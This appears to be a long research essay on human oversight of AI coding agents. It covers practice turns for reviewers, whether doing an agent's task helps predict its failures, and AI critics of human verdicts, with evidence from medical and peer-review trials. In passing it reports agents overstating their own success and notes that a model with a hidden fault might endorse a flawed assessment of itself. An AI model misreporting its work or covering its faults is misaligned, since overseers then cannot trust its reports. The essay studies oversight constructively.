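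The engineer should do the task before she sees the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency of people to agree with a decision they have seen before forming their own. If she has already read the agent's noon test, she will probably find noon a natural time to test. She can open the agent's version afterwards, and comparing the two has the further benefit of teaching her about the agent.

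She also needs feedback, because comparing her version with the agent's won't reveal a mistake they share, such as a noon test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, and stresses that practice must include feedback and a conscious effort to improve. For a past bug, the feedback can be a hidden set of tests written after the real failure, plus twenty minutes with a colleague who knows what happened.

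How often the overseer should take a turn is mostly guesswork. Copying the simulator's schedule would mean 10 minutes of manual work for every 20 of review, which is far too much. Switching too often may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people handed the tracking task to the automation between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse with more switches. Performance seemed to suffer less when people chose when to switch, though the analysis was preliminary. Engineers could therefore choose when to take a turn, but not which case they work on.

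Legal minimums in other professions are the nearest guides to how much practice an overseer needs to stay skilled. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, or about four and a half hours a week. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days. These rules show that regulators think recent practice is worth requiring, but nobody derived them from a measured rate of forgetting.

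Waiting for the agent to fail before retraining the overseers is the only schedule that clearly doesn't work. In Gan and Gan's example, a team loses 10 per cent of its checking skill each month, and new training takes effect only in the fourth month. To have 1 unit of skill left after three months of loss, the team must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372 units. A team with only just enough skill today will fall short before the retraining helps.

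### Whole tasks, slices and jobs beyond the engineer

The invoice bug takes two hours to fix by hand, so an engineer can do the whole task. But agents now also take on jobs that would take her days. Suppose the agent moves the company's whole billing system to a new database in an afternoon, using forty steps. No manager will let each of twelve engineers spend two weeks repeating that for practice, so each can only do part of it.

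A November 2026 survey suggests which slices to choose. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they break problems down less, use the debugger less and read documentation less often. (A debugger is a tool for pausing a program to see what it is doing.) Each of these can become an exercise of an hour or less:

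- Before opening the agent's plan for the move, the engineer sketches her own: what has to happen, in what order, and what could lose data.
- She takes one invoice that came out wrong in a test copy and traces it to the cause without the agent.
- She picks one thing the agent assumed about the new database, such as how it stores time zones, and checks it in the manual.

The first of these is probably the best use of her time, because it makes her think about the whole job in a small fraction of the time. It also discourages a shortcut Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan.

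Redoing a slice of the job keeps one ability in use, but it is a poor way to check the whole job. If one of the forty steps is faulty and the engineer redoes three at random, she has a 7.5 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. Many of the worst faults are mismatches between steps, as when step 9 stores dates in one format and step 31 reads them in another. The chance that her three steps include both is (3 × 2) / (40 × 39), or about 0.4 per cent. Practice on slices also doesn't show that she could take over the whole move if the agent stopped at step 20.

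Keeping part of the live task might also help people stay alert. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 pilots on a simulated flight where automation found and identified targets. The pilots responded faster to warning lights and gauges when they handled the final step, releasing the weapon, than when the automation did everything. Hancock had expected full automation to free them for their other tasks. But he measured their reactions to other instruments, not whether they caught a wrong target. Engineers already handle the final step too, since they approve each change, and that hasn't stopped them from approving changes without checking them. The pilots had to check the target and the weapon first, so the part people keep probably needs to include some real judgement.

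The hardest case is work the engineer couldn't do with any amount of time. For example, the agent might match millions of payments to invoices using a method nobody on the team would have thought of. The engineer can still write a slow, obvious version that handles fifty invoices and compare the results. This keeps her able to recognise a wrong answer and may well find one, but it won't tell her whether the agent's method fails on the fifty-millionth payment, or why it works at all. Turns then help her stay competent at the parts people can still check, but they are no longer a way to oversee the agent, and the company needs some other check on the rest.

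### A schedule for the twelve engineers

If each engineer reviews for two hours a day, five days a week, at four minutes a change, each completes 150 reviews a week and the team completes 1,800. The review hours are invented, so a company should use its own.

Each two-hour block starts with ten minutes of practice on a current bug. The engineer takes the first bug report in her queue and, before opening the agent's change, writes down which files it should touch and what test would show that the bug is fixed. Once every four weeks, she also fixes a past bug by hand from start to finish, with two hours for the work and twenty minutes for feedback. Three engineers do this longer exercise each week, so few reviewers are away from the queue at once. One engineer spends two hours a week choosing and preparing cases.

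| Activity | Team hours a week | Reviews forgone a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute slices, 12 engineers × 5 days | 10 | 150 |
| Whole past bug, 3 engineers × 2 h 20 min | 7 | 105 |
| Preparing cases | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 19 | 285 |

This takes each engineer a little over an hour and a half per week on average, or about 16 per cent of the team's reviewing time. The net loss of time is somewhat smaller, because a test the engineer writes for a live bug is useful and may speed up the review that follows.

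Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to the 285 changes. If they ship unreviewed, the catch rate in the remaining reviews has to rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.158), or about 1.19, for the team to catch as many bad changes as before. A team that used to catch 50 of every 100 bad changes in the queue would have to catch about 59 of every 100 it still reviews. The simulator groups improved by much more, from 35 to 62 per cent, but on a very different task and for half an hour. If the changes wait for review instead, they ship later. If the company hires to cover the gap, it needs about half of one engineer's time.

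A company that can't do all of it should decide what to cut based on how its engineers review. If they review in short bursts between other work, their attention has less time to sag, and the company can drop the daily slices. That leaves 9 hours and 135 reviews a week. If they review for hours at a stretch and nobody would ever need to finish a job without the agent, the slices are the part to keep. New engineers should get more whole bugs than veterans. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes deliberately giving people some tasks that an AI would otherwise do. For junior staff, it recommends tasks at the edge of what they can manage over shadowing an agent.

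### Signs that the turns have stopped working

The pressure to drop the turns will grow as the agent and its automated checks get better. Gan and Gan show this with a model of an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of missed errors. With a weaker automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when the checker first fails. With the best checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice, and it catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works but 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. The numbers are illustrative, but the managers in the model are being sensible when they drop practice, because they almost never have to step in.

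A company can watch for the following:

- Engineers skip turns when the queue is long. The company should log planned and completed turns, and treat a run of missed ones as a staffing problem. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator, which had encouraged manual flying, was poorly placed to tell how often pilots did any.
- Everyone chooses easy cases. If the whole bugs take forty minutes and nobody ever fails the hidden tests, someone other than the engineer should be assigning them, partly at random.
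- The engineer's version looks like the agent's, down to the names of the variables. She may have looked first, or asked another AI.
- She rushes her reviews after a turn to clear the backlog. This can cancel the benefit, and it is easy to see in the time spent per change.
- She gets better at writing changes but catches no more bad ones. The turns are then keeping her ready to take over, which may be worth something, but they are not improving her reviews.

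The first sign needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. A reactor operator who falls short of the required shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to active duty. A gentler rule would be enough for the engineers, such as having a colleague check an engineer's approvals if she skips two turns in a row at fixing a whole bug, until she has fixed one.

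## Whether doing the AI's task helps people predict the AI

An engineer who has fixed a bug by hand knows where she struggled, and it's natural to think she can now guess where the agent will struggle. The argument goes like this:

1. Doing the task shows a person what it demands.
2. The AI meets those demands much as a person does, so it finds the same parts hard.
3. The person can therefore foresee the AI's mistakes.

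The Copenhagen nurses said that learning to operate helped them anticipate the surgeon, but nurses and surgeons are both people. The weakest part of the argument that doing an AI's task helps a person predict the AI is the assumption that the person and the AI find the same parts hard.

### What a turn at the task can miss

Even people who do a whole task sometimes don't learn what it requires. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source software. The first change in each pair did its job but introduced a defect, which the second fixed. In one case, a contributor to Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, changed it to recognise virtual environments (self-contained sets of installed packages) by looking for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change, but environments made with the package manager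 conda don't contain that file, and the problem surfaced 23 days later. The median gap between the two changes in a pair was 88 days.

The contributor had done the task by hand without learning that it required thinking about conda. When Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to 11 AI models, the models completed 60.7 per cent of them on average. They both completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8 per cent of all tasks, or about a quarter of those they completed. Once told about the defect, they could fix it in 91.2 per cent of cases.

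Here people and AI make the same mistakes, but an engineer still couldn't foresee the agent's mistake, because she would probably make it herself. These pairs show that doing the task helps an engineer predict the agent mainly where she found something hard and noticed that it was hard. Because every pair began with a human mistake, they aren't evidence of how often people and agents miss the same things.

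### Whether people and AI find the same things hard

The most direct recent comparison is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to 18 models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the kinds people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the kinds the models did worst on.

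This negative correlation may not hold for code, where it would mean that an engineer who expected the agent to fail where she had struggled would do worse than someone guessing at random. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. In areas where models are strong, such as logic, they may have had to write trickier questions to get a failure. Those questions would trip up people too, which could produce some of the correlation. The human scores also came from a larger set of draft questions than the model scores did. And 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which rarely matter in code review.

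Other comparisons have found that people and models partly agree on which tasks are hard. *HUME* (2025) compared them on 19 combinations of a text task and a language, and found a correlation of 0.52. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used newspaper word puzzles with 10,000 players each, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' miss rate. At these correlations, one ranking accounts for about 8 to 27 per cent of the variation in the other, so a person's sense of difficulty is a weak guide to the AI on tasks like these.

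Doing the task may also be getting less useful for predicting the AI. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human difficulty and model difficulty diverge as models become better at reasoning. An engineer's own experience may therefore help less in predicting today's agents than it did with those of two years ago.

For programming, the best evidence is a review of logs in *CentaurEval* (2025). Human experts given an hour often failed when they had to work out the requirements, break the problem down and write the code all at once. The AI sometimes relied on misleading old code instead of reasoning from what the task required. An engineer doing such a task would certainly notice the time pressure, but she might disregard the old code so automatically that she never considered that it could mislead the AI.

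A model's failures also don't generalise well, even to very similar questions. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four near-copies and counted a question as passed if the model answered it correctly four times running. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of passing a given question. If its failures came from missing skills, they would cluster in the same groups, and it would pass all four questions in a group almost as often. If its failures on the near-copies were unrelated, it would pass all four in 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent, of the groups. The actual figure was 80.5 per cent. So an engineer who learns that the agent mishandled an invoice date shouldn't assume it will mishandle a receipt date.

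However, different models tended to fail on the same near-copy. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students matched one another better than they matched the students' results. A second AI's mistakes might therefore be a better guide to the agent than the engineer's own difficulties, though neither study tested this for code.

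### People who did the machine's own task

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, came close to testing the whole argument. They collected images that image-recognition software had mislabelled, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Participants saw each image with two labels and guessed which one the software had assigned. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

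In a harder version, participants chose from 48 labels. One group tried to guess the machine's answer, and 88 per cent of its members agreed with the machine more often than chance. A separate group said what each image looked like, which was the machine's task, and the figure was 90 per cent. The similar results are the best support in the literature for the idea that doing a machine's task reveals something about its answers.

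However, Zhou and Firestone told the people guessing the machine's answers that those answers were surprising, and they always included the machine's label among the choices. The experiments tested whether people could tell which mistake the machine had made, but not whether they could tell when it would make one. An overseer needs to know that first, because nobody tells the engineer which of the forty changes in her queue contains the error.

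Zhou and Firestone also suggest that people could learn to do this better. With images that looked like television static, participants became more accurate as they went along. But the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from the process of elimination.

The same task can be very different for a person and a machine. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people do the task on which developers train language models, which is to read some text from the web and guess the next token (a word or part of one). People were right 29 per cent of the time and GPT-3 56 per cent. Even a very small model beat every person. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored only 26 to 32 per cent.

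Part of the gap came from awkward word fragments, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have benefited from storing more general knowledge than people do. The game also measured how well people predict text rather than models. It is still a useful warning, because an engineer who fixes a bug by hand does the agent's job without going through the training that determined how the agent does it.

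### Why experience can mislead

People tend to assume that problems they find hard are also hard for an AI, even when they aren't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school maths problems. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict its performance. They expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, but human difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of another 222 people, who predicted how a person would do.

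Seeing the AI's results didn't correct this. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, this would yield an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI.

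At the end, 34 per cent of participants chose to give everything to the AI when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who saw the AI beat humans at hard problems concluded that it must be better at easy ones too.

A swap could make this habit worse, because it gives the engineer a vivid sense of what is hard for a person just before she thinks about the agent. Nobody appears to have tested this. As a precaution, the company could describe the exercise as studying a tool, as Shneiderman would, and avoid giving the agent a personality.

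More capable models can make overconfidence a bigger problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Each participant saw a model's answer to one question and said whether it changed their view of how the model would do on another. The researchers used these examples to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models.

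Their score rises when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong, with a weight that depends on how serious a mistake is. For a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models. For a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it had the worst, at 0.379 against 0.392 for a far smaller model. The difference is small and these models are now old, but it is still plausible that GPT-4 did worse because people see a strong model do something impressive and expect too much of it elsewhere. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

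Trying harder to imagine the other side's point of view doesn't seem to help, at least between people. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), ran 25 experiments on this. Overall, instructions to take someone else's perspective made people slightly less accurate about that person, by 0.23 standard deviations. In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions:

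| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 |
| Imagined a day in their partner's life | 4.0 |
| Asked their partner about half the questions | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on which half |
| Asked their partner about all the questions | 8.6 |

Asking helped only with the questions the couple had discussed. People also had little idea how well they had done. On average they thought they had got 13.7 right but had got only 6.2, and those who had asked were about as confident as those who had only imagined.

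In a swap, the engineer does the work instead of just imagining it, a distinction that Eyal and colleagues also make. They cite an experiment in which people judged someone's emotional reactions to pictures much better by looking at the pictures than by watching the person's face. But this works only if the judge and the other person react alike. They also warn that a sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded gets a poor idea of lifelong blindness. An engineer who fixes a bug to find out what it is like for the agent may have the same problem.

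An overseer also can't just rely on the agent's own assessment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex assessed finished attempts at 100 coding tasks. On average, they predicted success 73 per cent of the time, but the true rate was 35 per cent. The nearest equivalent to asking a human partner is to run the agent and look at its output.

### A document or a practice round instead

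As a way to learn to predict an AI agent, swapping roles should be judged against easier ways of getting to know it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two of these easier ways in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*. Sixty people, most of them keen video game players, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second one flown by an AI. They had to identify targets and the targets' weapons, and identifying the weapons was riskier. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to have it identify the weapons.

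Twenty people first read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another twenty had a practice round with the AI. The last twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes and took a three-question quiz on what the AI would do in particular situations.

| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
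| Quiz score (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Average game score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of game scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The quiz was very short and each group had only twenty people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The two methods seemed to teach different things. People who had read the document explained the AI's behaviour by its internal rules more often, but eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were good at predicting the AI's route but usually didn't understand how it chose its targets.

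The groups differed more clearly in strategy. Both prepared groups were more likely than the unprepared group to send the AI after weapons (*p* = 0.021), especially in the first two rounds. The unprepared group began to learn this strategy later. People who had read the document took direct control of the AI more often and used its automatic mode less. Those who had practised used the automatic mode more in the early rounds, and eight of them said it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration.

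The document seems to have made people cautious about their own safety. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the AI and reliably earned about 1,300 points, 600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged. But the AI couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself, so these players missed the bonus for finishing early. The best players took some of the risk themselves and earned both bonuses, though many others who tried this lost more than they gained. Similarly, an engineer who reads that the agent is bad at dates may check the dates carefully and not much else.

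Neither method was a swap, but all three groups did something like the AI's task, because their own aircraft searched for the same targets. The unprepared group still averaged only 1.5 on the quiz. The example question that Bowers and colleagues published has two possible answers, and if the other questions did too, someone guessing would average 1.5. The study didn't test swapping, since every participant flew, but it gives little reason to think that doing the same work is enough to understand a partner that follows different rules.

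Technical knowledge didn't reliably help either. Within the two prepared groups, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for those without it. Bowers and colleagues think the experienced people may have brought assumptions that didn't fit this AI, which followed simple fixed rules. They recommend combining a document, structured practice and time to explore. That seems sensible, although no group in the study received all three.

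### Predict first, then compare

The most promising use of a swap is to have the engineer make a prediction that the agent's output can prove wrong:

1. The company picks an old bug whose later consequences it knows, and prepares a copy of the code without the fix.
2. The engineer reads the bug report and writes down where she thinks the agent will fail, with a probability for each failure.
3. She fixes the bug by hand, then writes a second set of predictions without changing the first.
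4. A colleague runs the agent on the bug five times. A single run could mislead her, since about half of the shortfall in reliability that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that models got right on some attempts and wrong on others.
5. The two of them check every version, including hers, against tests written after the original failure.
6. They add anything she didn't expect to a short document about the agent that all twelve engineers can read.

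Comparing her predictions with the agent's output may teach her more than the turn itself, which gives her information about the task and herself but not about the agent. Writing the predictions down first matters because people who see a mistake can easily believe they would have predicted it. The participants who made 60 choices in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment got plenty of feedback, but they saw only whether each answer was right. Seeing how the agent failed, next to a written guess, should be more informative, though this too is untested.

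In an invented case, customers who changed their email address kept getting receipts at the old one. An engineer spent ninety minutes on the fix, mostly finding the nine places where the code looks up an address. The code also contains a function that returns the address a customer first signed up with. The team stopped using that function last year.

| Part of the job | How she found it | Her prediction that the agent would fail | The agent's five runs |
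|---|---|---|---|
| Find all nine places | Slow and tedious | 70% | No failures |
| Avoid the old function | Easy, since the whole team knows about it | 5% | Failed in four |
| Redirect receipts already waiting to go out | Didn't think of it | None | Failed in all five |

She expected the agent to miss some of the nine places because the search had worn her out, but an agent can search a whole codebase without getting bored. She gave little thought to the old function because avoiding it took her no effort. The agent lacked the team's knowledge and copied code that looked relevant, much like the AI in *CentaurEval*. She and the agent both missed the waiting receipts, and only the test from the original failure exposed the omission.

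In her next review she can spend less time looking for places the agent missed and more time checking whether it has reused something obsolete. She should also ask what happens to work already in progress, whoever wrote the change. But she shouldn't trust these lessons too far until she has tried them on other bugs, such as one involving phone numbers, because a model's failure on one question is weak evidence of how it will do on a nearly identical one.

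The company can also add a prediction to the ten-minute exercise that starts each review block. The engineer already writes down which files the change should touch, and guessing where the agent will go wrong takes another minute. She reads the agent's version next anyway, so she could compare her guess with the result five times a week instead of once every four weeks, though without the hidden tests.

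If the company records how the agent's changes turn out, it may eventually stop needing her guesses. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) estimate an agent's chance of success on a new coding task from features of the task and the agent's results elsewhere. She could use such a forecast to decide which changes to read most carefully, but not what to look for in them.

Keeping both sets of predictions lets the company check whether fixing the bug by hand improves them. If her second set is no better than her first after a dozen or so bugs, the company should keep the predictions and comparisons but stop expecting the hand-written fixes to help her predict the agent. The fixes would then be worth the two hours they take only if they kept up her attention and skill.

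## Having the AI critique the overseer's work

In the other half of the swap, the agent takes the engineer's place and points out what it thinks is wrong with something she has written or decided. This takes much less of her time than fixing a bug by hand, and researchers have tested it on a larger scale. Clinicians and peer reviewers have worked with AI critics in randomised trials covering thousands of cases. They weren't overseeing an AI, though, so the results don't directly apply to overseers.

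### What the agent reviews and when it comments

The agent can critique an engineer's own attempt at a bug, her verdict on a change, or the way the whole team reviews. A company could set these up as follows:

| What the agent critiques | What it sees | When it comments | Who decides | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's attempt at the agent's task | The bug report, the old code and her finished change | After she finishes, before anyone runs the hidden tests | The engineer | Her first version, the comments, her replies and the test results |
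| The engineer's verdict on a change | The bug report, the change, her verdict and her reason, but not her name | After she commits to a verdict, before the change ships | The engineer | Her verdicts before and after, the comments and any later failure |
| The review process | The team's guidelines and totals, with names removed | Once a quarter | The team's manager | Each suggestion and why the manager took it or didn't |

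In every row, the agent advises and the human makes the final decision. If the engineer reads the agent's comment about her noon test and still approves the change, the change goes in.

The agent can critique an engineer's attempt during the practice sessions on old bugs. If the engineer fixed the receipts bug but forgot the receipts already waiting to go out, the agent might notice the omission, or it might complain about something harmless. The hidden tests help show which comments were right. The agent shouldn't see those tests beforehand, because it could then find the omission without any skill at reviewing.

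To critique a verdict, the agent needs a reason it can check, and "Approved" alone gives it almost nothing to check. If the overseer writes "Approved, because the new test covers the date logic," the agent can reply that the test never runs near midnight.

An AI critiquing its overseers' process might point out that engineers spend four minutes reviewing a change to the refund code, the same time they spend on a new button label. An AI developer could similarly ask a model to review the developer's written assessment of that model. Specific complaints, such as that the assessment misdescribes a test, would be useful because someone can check them. The model's agreement would be worth much less, because a model with a hidden fault might endorse an assessment that missed the fault.

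### Checking people's decisions as they work

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI critic on a large scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. While an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her original decision.

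*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, over 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the notes from a sample of visits. After a month's settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). They avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

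During the first month, the tool had achieved much less. Diagnostic errors were 6 per cent lower and treatment errors 4 per cent lower, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Penda could see why, because it also ran the tool silently for the clinicians who didn't have it. In both groups, between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were often ignoring or missing them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached people, and showed each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other.

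Timing was another problem. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. An engineer would probably find it just as awkward to reverse an approval after telling the support team that the invoice bug is fixed, so the agent should comment before she announces the fix.

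The clinicians also seemed to learn from the critiques. In the group with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45 per cent at the start to 35 per cent by the end, while in the other group it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

That doubt applies to the error figures too, because the physicians rated the notes without seeing the patients. A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for the clinic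 and the clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither figure shows a clear effect, and they point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other.

The notes did improve when clinicians had the tool. Expert reviewers had about 1.7 times the odds of judging the recorded diagnosis appropriate, and the treatment plans and completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts. Failures were rare enough that the trial could have missed a modest benefit to patients, and it could also have missed a benefit in rare but serious cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her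 refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Even a case that important to a family hardly changes the average for thousands of patients with fevers and coughs.

The Penda trials are good evidence that people who get an AI's critique produce work that looks better, but much weaker evidence that its results are better. The twelve engineers' company should therefore check whether the reviews have improved and also count the bad changes that reach customers.

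### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

A code reviewer judges work that someone else has done, so academic peer review is a closer match than medicine. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested an AI critic at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference. They randomly selected about half of its 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Each critique went through these steps:

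1. The reviewer submits a review, and the system waits an hour in case of small corrections.
2. Two copies of a language model read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. Each drafts comments on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks.
3. A third copy merges the drafts, a fourth removes anything wrong or nitpicky, and a fifth formats the result.
4. Automated tests check that the comments are constructive and do more than repeat the review. If the comments fail, the system starts again, and after a second failure it posts nothing.
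5. The reviewer revises the review or ignores the comments. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs can see them.

Each critique took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. Of the reviewers who received one, 26.6 per cent updated their review, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the critic's effect by leaving out reviews that the researchers had selected but that received no feedback, mostly because they were already good. Even if nobody updated those reviews, the figure for everyone selected would be 5,031 out of 22,467, or 22.4 per cent, still more than double the control group's.

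Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version came first, preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had used more than 60 per cent of the comments they received, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical revision.

The feedback hardly changed the verdicts. The average change in scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be chance. A clearer review can help a paper or hurt it, so this doesn't mean the feedback failed. But a critic can evidently improve how people explain a decision without making them reconsider it.

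The design made this likely, because the system could tell a reviewer that they had misunderstood the paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. It rarely told reviewers this, and most of its comments asked for more detail. If the engineers' company copied this system, "looks fine" might become a clear paragraph about date logic, but the noon test would still go through. The agent needs instructions to challenge the verdict itself and to say what evidence would change it.

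Models have also become better critics since that trial. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge agreed with them. These preferences are a reason to expect useful comments from a current model, though they don't prove that its criticisms are right.

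### False alarms and missed errors in code review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to critique code written by other models. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes a test that is very close to having an AI critique an overseer's verdict. Models trained to critique code reviewed ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks didn't involve code.

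The critics also invented bugs, which could lead a person to make a mistake she would otherwise have avoided. A contractor working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is a good argument for leaving the decision with the engineer.

Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but they are still unreliable judges of finished code. Agents as overconfident as those based on GPT-5.2-Codex would probably approve too many changes. The models Patel and colleagues tested were much better at fixing a hidden defect once someone had described it than at avoiding it unprompted. An engineer may therefore get more from the agent by asking about a particular worry than by asking whether the change looks good.

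False alarms are a problem because most changes are fine. Suppose the twelve engineers approve 1,600 changes a week, of which 80 are bad. The company can set the critic to comment on any suspicion or only on strong ones. With invented error rates, the results might be:

| | Comments on any suspicion | Comments on strong suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes flagged | 56 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Good changes flagged | 152 of 1,520 | 30 of 1,520 |
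| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 57% |
| Time to check them, at 4 minutes each | 13.9 hours | 4.7 hours |

The more sensitive setting finds 16 more bad changes for about nine more hours of work, or 35 minutes each. That would be worthwhile if a wrong invoice run takes the support team a day to sort out, but that holds only if engineers keep reading carefully when almost three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Penda found that clinicians might begin to ignore alerts if the threshold was too low. It relaxed some alerts about missing patient history because, although they weren't unreasonable, acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much.

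A silent critic can mislead people as well. Korom and colleagues compared the last signal the tool gave in each visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The signals were informative about diagnosis and treatment but useless about the choice of tests. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits with a green signal. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these figures are rough. Still, a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong. Penda had added the green tick because people kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Engineers could instead use a message such as "review finished, no comments", which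 would show that no alert was coming without sounding like approval.

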